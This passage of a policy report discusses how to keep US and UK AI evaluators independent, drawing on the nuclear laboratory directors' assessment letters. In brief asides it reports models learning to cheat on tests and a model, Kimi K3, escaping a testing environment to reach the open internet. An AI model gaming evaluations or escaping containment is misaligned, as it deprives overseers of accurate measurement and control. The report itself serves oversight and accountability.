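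When developers publish UK AISI's findings, they partly protect the institute from suppression. Once the institute has told an American company about a vulnerability, a British minister cannot easily stop the company from mentioning it. The company can still leave out an embarrassing result or describe it in milder terms, so the cards complement the institute's own reports but cannot replace them.

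UK AISI also had influence inside the government while continuing to report. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These connections lend some support to the American officials who want CAISI closer to the President, because they show that an evaluator can advise the head of government and keep reporting, at least for a time.

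Britain has done something similar to what CAISSI's critics fear. Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the government. The move caused less alarm partly because it was public and there was no halt on publication beforehand. An evaluator's distance from the head of government probably matters less than whether its findings still become public.

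Britain's institute has also faced an easier test than it may appear. The vulnerabilities were in American companies' products, so publishing them embarrassed OpenAI and Anthropic more than British ministers. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 also covered a foreign model. A harder test would be a finding that the British government wanted to hide, such as a dangerous fault in a system it had just bought for the health service. Burnham published the institute's blunt letter in November, but he was calling for global action on AI at the time, and the letter supported his case.

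### How UK AISI could lose its independence

UK AISI's independence depends on habits and interests that a government could abandon. Ministers have funded it, let it publish and found its advice useful. Developers give it access voluntarily, partly because it finds faults they want to fix. Its staff have a reputation to protect and could embarrass the government by resigning. All of this strengthens its position, but none of it obliges a minister to accept an unwelcome report.

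A future Prime Minister could replace the institute's directors after an unwelcome report, or tell them to send their findings only to ministers. The institute has no equivalent of the rule that the laboratory directors' letters must reach the President and Congress unaltered. A minister who wanted a large investment from an AI company might ask for milder language about its newest model. If the directors agreed, outsiders would see only the milder version.

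Funding could be another source of pressure on UK AISI. The institute can lose money through an ordinary budget decision, which a minister could blame on the economy. The £120 million that the government promised in October 2026 makes a cut unlikely for now, but it also gives the institute more to lose if it later has to tell a government something unwelcome.

The developers could weaken UK AISI without ministers' involvement. A company that disliked its findings could give the testers less time, an older version of the model, or no access at all. It could then hire a private evaluator and say that independent experts had checked its product. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit private evaluators' access and dispense with their work. They have much the same freedom with a government institute that relies on voluntary agreements. The British government could respond by threatening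 regulation, but only if ministers at the time thought the tests were worth a dispute with the company.

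## What an assessment letter for AI evaluators would need

Nobody seems to have proposed in print that AI evaluators write letters like those of the laboratory directors, although a short search could easily have missed such a proposal. The comparison below is therefore this report's own. It covers each part of the nuclear law in turn and what that part would have changed in 2026 if Congress had already required CAISI's director to write a yearly letter about the most capable AI models.

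### An author and fixed questions

One person should sign the letter, as each laboratory director does. That would have been awkward in 2026, when Burns ran CAISI for four days and Fall for three months. On December 1 the author would presumably have been Arvind Raman, who was also running NIST. Requiring his signature would have made the informal reporting line to the White House less useful to anyone who wanted softer conclusions, because he would have had to put his own name to them. It would not have kept Burns or Fall in the job. Congress could also ask the center's senior technical official to sign, so at least one author knows the tests well.

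The most important question in the nuclear letters is whether the country needs an underground test. The closest equivalent for AI is probably whether any model is dangerous enough that the President or Congress should restrict it. A director who answered yes would name the model, describe what it did in the tests, and explain why a milder remedy, such as better safeguards from the developer, would not be enough. As in the nuclear letters, the director should also be able to list measures that might help but are not necessary.

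The director should also answer some duller questions every year:

- which of the most capable models the center tested, and which it did not;
- how much each model helped with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and whether testers could defeat its safeguards;
- whether the center's test methods are good enough to support these answers;
- what has changed since the last letter.

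Fixed questions make it harder to drop a subject quietly. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate". In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that CAISI's latest assessments no longer included this material. If a law had included the question, the director would have had to answer it or leave a visible gap.

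A yearly question would have had little effect on the decisions about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, because the administration had made them by July, months before the letter was due. The director could only have recorded afterward whether the export controls had seemed necessary.

### The route to Congress

The CAISI director's superiors include the head of NIST, the Commerce Secretary and perhaps White House officials. The law could require each of them to pass the letter on unaltered. It would be simpler to copy the rule for the Pentagon's test director, whose report goes to Congress and the Defense Secretary at the same time. Under either rule, Congress would have received the findings that CAISI reportedly had to stop publishing in June, but the public would have seen them only if the letter was unclassified.

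A ban on changing CAISI's findings would be a precaution against the White House's growing role in the center, as no published account describes an official rewriting one. The ban would need to take effect earlier than the ban for the nuclear laboratories, which applies only once a director submits the report. Congress could bar anyone outside the center from requiring approval of a draft, except through a security review with a deadline.

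Superiors should be free to disagree in separate comments. Cairncross may have had a good security reason for the June halt, and he could have explained it to Congress in comments sent with the findings he wanted kept private. A rule allowing comments would not have stopped him from halting publication. Developers should also be able to comment, as the armed services do on the Pentagon's test reports, but they should not be able to delay the letter.

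If the letter did not reach Congress on time, the director would have to brief the relevant committees. In 2026 members of Congress had to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing, and Khanna gave the Commerce Secretary until September 1 to answer. A required briefing would have given them the findings without their asking, although not until the following March. It would not have covered the framework documents that Protect Democracy sued for, because those are rules written by other officials. Congress should also require the director to bring the letter to the briefing. PolicyRisk's text of the nuclear statute does not guarantee this.

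### Protection for the director and the staff

Even if Congress had extended the laboratory directors' individual-views clause to CAISI, it would not have protected Burns. He had barely arrived, and the reported objection was to his former employer, not to anything he had told the President or Congress. The clause would have applied if someone had punished Fall for briefing a committee, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

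The clause should also cover staff. The two former officials who described the White House arrangement to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to protect current employees from repercussions. James Doyle lost his whistleblower case partly because his complaint was debatable, and most disputes about AI tests would be too. The clause should therefore protect an employee who tells Congress that the center has underestimated a model, even if nobody has broken a law.

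CAISI's employees may already have one protection that the laboratory directors lack. Because they are federal employees, the salary law that GAO applied to Thomas Scully would cover them if Congress has kept it in its spending laws. An official who silenced them could then lose part of their salary, but the penalty would probably come too late to help anyone.

### Missing evidence and a second evaluator

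A laboratory director must report anything that made it harder to judge the weapons. CAISI's director would need the same duty to report models that a company refused to provide, older versions supplied in place of the newest one, tests cut short, and staff shortages. That requirement would have partly made up for the deletion of the May announcement, because Congress would have learned which companies had let CAISI test their models. It would not have given CAISI access to any model or stopped the White House from assigning classified cyber tests to other agencies, though the director could have reported being unable to see the results.

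Finally, the assessment would need a challenge from people who do not work for the letter's author. In a message published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a director of the lab said he had heard from Livermore's teams, and CAISI's director could similarly hear from UK AISI before signing.

The two institutes already work together. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to Khanna. A joint assessment is a weaker check than a challenge, because the two teams settle on one conclusion. For the letter, UK AISI would run its own tests and then question CAISI's draft. When OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities and did not credit CAISI with any, CAISI's director could have learned from such a challenge what the center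 might have missed. The challenge would not have affected the June halt or the change of directors.

UK AISI would be a better challenger in one respect than Livermore is for Los Alamos. The two weapons laboratories depend on the same budget, while UK AISI gets no money from the Commerce Department. But both AI evaluators depend on the same companies for access, so both have a reason not to offend them. The United States might also withhold its most secret results from a foreign government. If so, the challenger for those tests would have to be American, perhaps the NSA or a national laboratory.

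### Where the comparison with warheads is weakest

The government owns its warheads and can take one apart at any time. CAISI has to ask companies for their models, and a company may be less willing to agree if Congress will read the results. The letter could still report a refusal, and customers, investors and members of Congress would all want to know that a leading developer had turned the testers away. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published unflattering findings by UK AISI without ending its access. And CAISI doesn't need permission to test an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. But if two or three of the leading companies refused, the letter would mostly list refusals, and only a law requiring access could fix that.

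AI models also lack the certified standard that warheads have. The director can instead compare a model's test results with those of earlier models, with its developer's claims, and with danger levels that the center sets in advance. Comparisons from year to year can mislead if models learn to cheat on the tests, a problem that CAISI's research blog discusses, according to NIST's page for the center. But the nuclear standard is less firm than it looks. JASON reported that some military requirements had changed so that warheads could stay certified, and the weapons chiefs never defined how far a margin must exceed the uncertainty. Laboratory directors also use a good deal of judgment, although they have much better data than AI evaluators do.

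The difference in size is harder to answer. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* reports that more than 1,000 people contribute to a single director's letter. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said the experts it needs could easily earn more at private companies.

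A small office can still write a useful letter if it tests only a few leading models and states what it left out. Most of the work would be testing that CAISI does anyway. The center could also use the letter to tell Congress each year what it could not afford to do, though this would not make its funding any harder to cut.

Finally, the nuclear letters are secret, but AI findings are useful to the public. The Associated Press article on the center compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles and publish the data. A hospital choosing an AI model would also want to know whether the model's safeguards work. The director could write an unclassified letter with a classified annex, as the law already requires for the laboratory directors' notices about harmful regulations. Attack methods and weapons details would go in the annex.

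If the letter is public, a director who knows that reporters and investors will read it may write more cautiously than one writing for a few people with clearances. Companies would also lobby harder over the wording. The director could be blunter in the annex, but an official could move too much into it. Even published reports may not stay public, since the Pentagon removed 25 years of test reports from public view. Congress could reduce that risk by having the center send the unclassified letter straight to the committees, which could then post it themselves.

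### A finding made in January

Suppose that in mid-January 2027 the center's testers find that a new model can attack a power grid with little human help. If CAISSI followed the nuclear calendar, the director would describe this finding in the letter due on December 1. The Secretary would forward the letter by February 1, 2028, and the President would send it to Congress by March 15, about 60 weeks after the finding.

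Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks models on an index of general capability. In its 2026 data, the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. At that pace, the leader could change about eight times before Congress read about a model released in January. This figure is rough, because a few unusually long stays would lower it. A dangerous model also stays dangerous after it loses first place, especially if its weights are open and thousands of people have copied them. But Congress would read about it too late to influence its release, and newer models might have the same ability by then.

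Most of the 60 weeks is spent waiting for December 1. If findings are equally likely on any day, the average wait is half the interval between letters. Officials then have about 15 weeks, on the nuclear calendar, to forward the letter.

| Schedule | Time allowed for forwarding | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly letter | 15 weeks | 41 weeks | 67 weeks |
| Letter every three months | 15 weeks | 21.5 weeks | 28 weeks |
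| Letter every three months | 2 weeks | 8.5 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Report within 15 days of a finding | None | About 2 weeks at most | About 2 weeks |

Even if officials forwarded them quickly, quarterly letters would take longer on average to reach Congress than the typical model stays in first place. Monthly letters would be fast enough, at about four weeks on average, but a small office would spend much of its time writing them. Reports triggered by events would be better.

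The facts about an AI model can change quickly, as they did with Kimi K3. Moonshot released it in July 2026, and the American and British institutes assessed it the same month. Khanna wrote that in August it escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet. On the nuclear letters' schedule, a letter about the escape would have reached Congress in March 2027, about seven months later. The joint assessment of the model's cyber capabilities was already on NIST's website, so publishing is faster than sending a letter when it is safe to publish.

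The law could require the director to report to the committees within 15 days when:

- a model crosses a danger level that the center set before the test;
- a developer refuses access, or releases a model without fixing a serious fault that the center reported;
- an official orders the center to stop a test or withhold a finding;
- the director resigns or someone dismisses the director.

The 15-day limit comes from the laboratory directors' duty to notify Congress about harmful regulations. If it had applied to CAISI, Congress would have heard about the reported halt on publication by late June, instead of learning of it from The Wall Street Journal.

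The center should set the danger levels in advance because a director who decides case by case can always wait for one more test. Without such levels, AI evaluators would have the same problem as John Browne, who had no definite tripwire for recommending a nuclear test. If a level were too low, the center would send Congress so many reports that members stopped reading them, and a director who feared the White House could set it too high.

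The yearly letter would still be worth having. If the law required only reports about events, a year without reports could mean that the models were safe, that the center had tested very little, or that someone had persuaded the director to keep quiet. With a letter due on a fixed date, the director would have to say which of these was true. The director could also use the letter to report slow problems, such as falling budgets or test methods that no longer work, which never produce a single event worth reporting.

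### The AI Security and Innovation Act

None of the main proposals in Congress in 2026 was designed around protected reports. The most direct one, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the center a legal basis inside NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill. The House received it on June 18 and its Science Committee advanced it on June 25, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the vote was unanimous.

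The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Secretary write a yearly report to Congress, according to a text dated two days before the bill's introduction.

| Element | Law for the laboratory directors | AI Security and Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Each director | The Commerce Secretary |
| Fixed questions | Condition of each weapon type; need for nuclear tests | Budget, goals, foreign competition, staffing, new capabilities |
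| Unaltered transmission | Required | None for the director's findings |
| Separate comments | Allowed | Not provided for |
| Fallback briefing | Required | None |
| Protection for individual views | Yes, without a penalty | None |
| Statement of impairments | Any matter with an adverse effect | Gaps in staffing |
| Second evaluator | Red teams required; rival laboratory's team optional | Cooperation with foreign institutes allowed |

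The Secretary would have to report to Congress on new AI capabilities that might affect national security, including some that the director expects in future. Congress would therefore learn something about the center's work, in the Secretary's words. The Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal.

Transformer argued that writing the center into law would help protect it from political influence. The bill would certainly make the center harder to abolish, but nobody tried to abolish CAISI in 2026, and two other provisions would have mattered more. Under the first, the director "shall be included" in any multi-agency White House process on AI policy and may send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the science adviser's office. This access would have made it harder to leave CAISI out of the talks on Mythos. The second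 lets the director decide whether to publish an assessment. An order to stop publishing would have overridden a decision that Congress had given to the director, although a director without job security might obey it.

Another clause of the bill could hinder publication, because it requires a developer's consent before information the developer gave the director can be made public. This protection is reasonable for trade secrets, and companies might refuse to cooperate without it. But a company could argue that test results depend on information it provided, and so claim the right to block unfavorable findings. Congress could prevent this by stating that the center may publish its own findings without the developer's consent.

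The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the center's current funding. FedScoop reported that Obernolte said at a July hearing that the center would eventually need about $100 million. He had proposed that amount in committee but withdrew it. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that capped the figure at $20 million. The center's legal basis would also expire after five years, and its staff would then have to seek renewal from a Congress and administration they might recently have annoyed.

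Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that had left the committee had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte hoped that the House would combine them and vote in December. Bills would lapse if Congress did not pass them before its term ended in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so their committee chairs would decide what to revive.

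### Bigger bills and a new home

The eleven bills came from a much larger draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would have roughly matched UK AISI's budget. But the Commerce Secretary would again have appointed the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), and the money would not have given the director a protected way to reach Congress.

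The draft's rules for developers became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. The act would require companies to report safety incidents and let independent organizations review their work. In November Trahan outlined a version that would keep stronger state laws, but she had not published its text by November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

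By early December there were two more proposals: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from House members of both parties, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that these proposals and the FRONTIER Act would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.

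A regulator that can block a model's release can also require access to the model, which would answer the biggest objection to the comparison with warheads. But the regulator would face much more pressure. An evaluator's finding that a model is dangerous might cost a company billions of dollars if the same agency then kept the model off the market. The company would lobby the agency, the Secretary and the President, any of whom might prefer a different finding. The more power a regulator has, the more it needs a separate evaluator that sends its findings to Congress whatever the regulator decides.

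Some lawmakers have also discussed moving the center to the Energy, War or State Department, according to Transformer's two sources. They worry that the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth conflicts with safety. The Energy Department has more experience with dangerous secrets, and its national laboratories have supercomputers. But it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it might not be disinterested either, and its NNSA reads the weapons laboratories' technical reports in draft. Moving the center there would bring it closer to relevant expertise and computing power, but would not settle who could edit or withhold its findings.

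The AI Security and Innovation Act would not lead to such a move soon. It would allow, but not require, the Secretary to study transferring the center, and the study would cover only places inside the Commerce Department. Making the center a separate agency there would remove one layer of superiors, NIST's leadership, but the Secretary, who in 2026 reportedly invited White House officials to help run CAISI, would still be in charge.

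### Removing the evaluator's head

A law that lets the President or the Secretary fire the director only for a good reason is the obvious protection against another dismissal like Burns's, but the Supreme Court made such laws much riskier on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled 6–3 that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the President. The decision overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind many independent agencies. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concluded that the President could now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will.

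On the same day, the Court did not let Trump fire Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's board. That ruling was narrow and was based on the administration's failure to let her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). An AI testing office would have trouble claiming the special treatment that a central bank gets.

It is less clear whether *Slaughter* covers an evaluator that only gives advice. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* describes the ruling as applying to the heads of agencies "exercising executive power". Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts as writing that the Federal Trade Commission "unquestionably" exercises it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the center's director no power to regulate, make rules or enforce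 anything. A lawyer could argue that someone who tests models and reports the results is not exercising executive power.

The other side would reply that the director works inside an executive department, signs agreements with companies and spends public money. A court might treat an official appointed by a Secretary differently from one appointed by the President, since Congress has traditionally had more freedom to protect lower officials from removal. The answer will remain uncertain until someone brings a case, and the director would be out of the job while it went on.

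Given this uncertainty, Congress has to weigh the evaluator's power against its protection from dismissal. If the evaluator can block models, as a licensing law might allow, it resembles the trade commission, and the President can probably fire its head at will. That protection is more likely to survive if the evaluator only tests and reports, but companies and officials can then ignore its findings. Congress could avoid some of this problem by splitting the jobs. A regulator whose head serves at the President's pleasure could make the decisions, and a separate evaluator could report to both the regulator and Congress.

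Congress can also discourage dismissals without forbidding them, as it did by requiring the President to explain any dismissal of the Pentagon's test director. Such a rule leaves the removal power alone, so *Slaughter* should not threaten it. It would have required the White House to give Congress an official explanation for Burns's departure. The explanation might have been evasive, but members could have questioned it and compared it with later ones. Whoever replaced a dismissed author would also inherit the duty to write the letter, so the dismissal would not cancel it.

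### A contractor-run laboratory

Another way to keep evaluators at a distance from their political superiors is to have a contractor employ them, as at the weapons laboratories. If a contractor had run CAISI, the White House would have found it harder to remove Burns in four days, and officials could not simply have moved the center's senior staff into the White House. The White House could still have halted publication, because the government can write limits on publication into a contract. It could have left the contractor out of the Mythos decisions just as easily.

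A contractor could also pay more than the government. The AI Security and Innovation Act addresses pay inside the government by letting the Secretary hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the Vice President's. That would help a small office, but leading AI companies can offer much more.

Under this arrangement, pressure would come through the contractor's income instead of the director's job. NNSA gave Livermore's contractor about $46.6 million of an available $51.1 million award fee for fiscal year 2025, or 91 percent, according to *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us* by Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the laboratory. That fee was more than four times CAISI's yearly budget. A company with that much at stake each year might ask its director to soften criticism in the letter. The government could pay an AI evaluator a fixed fee that does not depend on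 anyone's opinion of the findings.

The contract would be another weak point, as the Pentagon's testers found when Hegseth halted the work of the contractor that managed their data. An AI evaluator would need a multiyear contract with a long notice period and a rule that the government must give Congress its reasons before ending the contract. Congress would still have to fund the work every year, as it does for the weapons laboratories.

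A suitable contractor would also be hard to find. Most people who understand advanced AI models work for companies that make them, invest in them or sell services to their makers. A university or nonprofit research center might be independent enough if it did not depend on AI companies for grants or computing power.

A new laboratory would cost far more than CAISSI and take years to set up. A cheaper option is to keep the center in the government and hire an existing national laboratory as its second evaluator. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill, already proposes using the Energy Department's laboratories to test what AI systems can do, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. One of the bill's sponsors, Maria Cantwell, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Her own AI framework, released in October, also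 includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A national laboratory could work with classified results that UK AISI might not be allowed to see. If its scientists disagreed with CAISSI's director, the director would have to summarize their objections in the letter, and an official who wanted to hide a finding would have to keep both institutions from reporting it.
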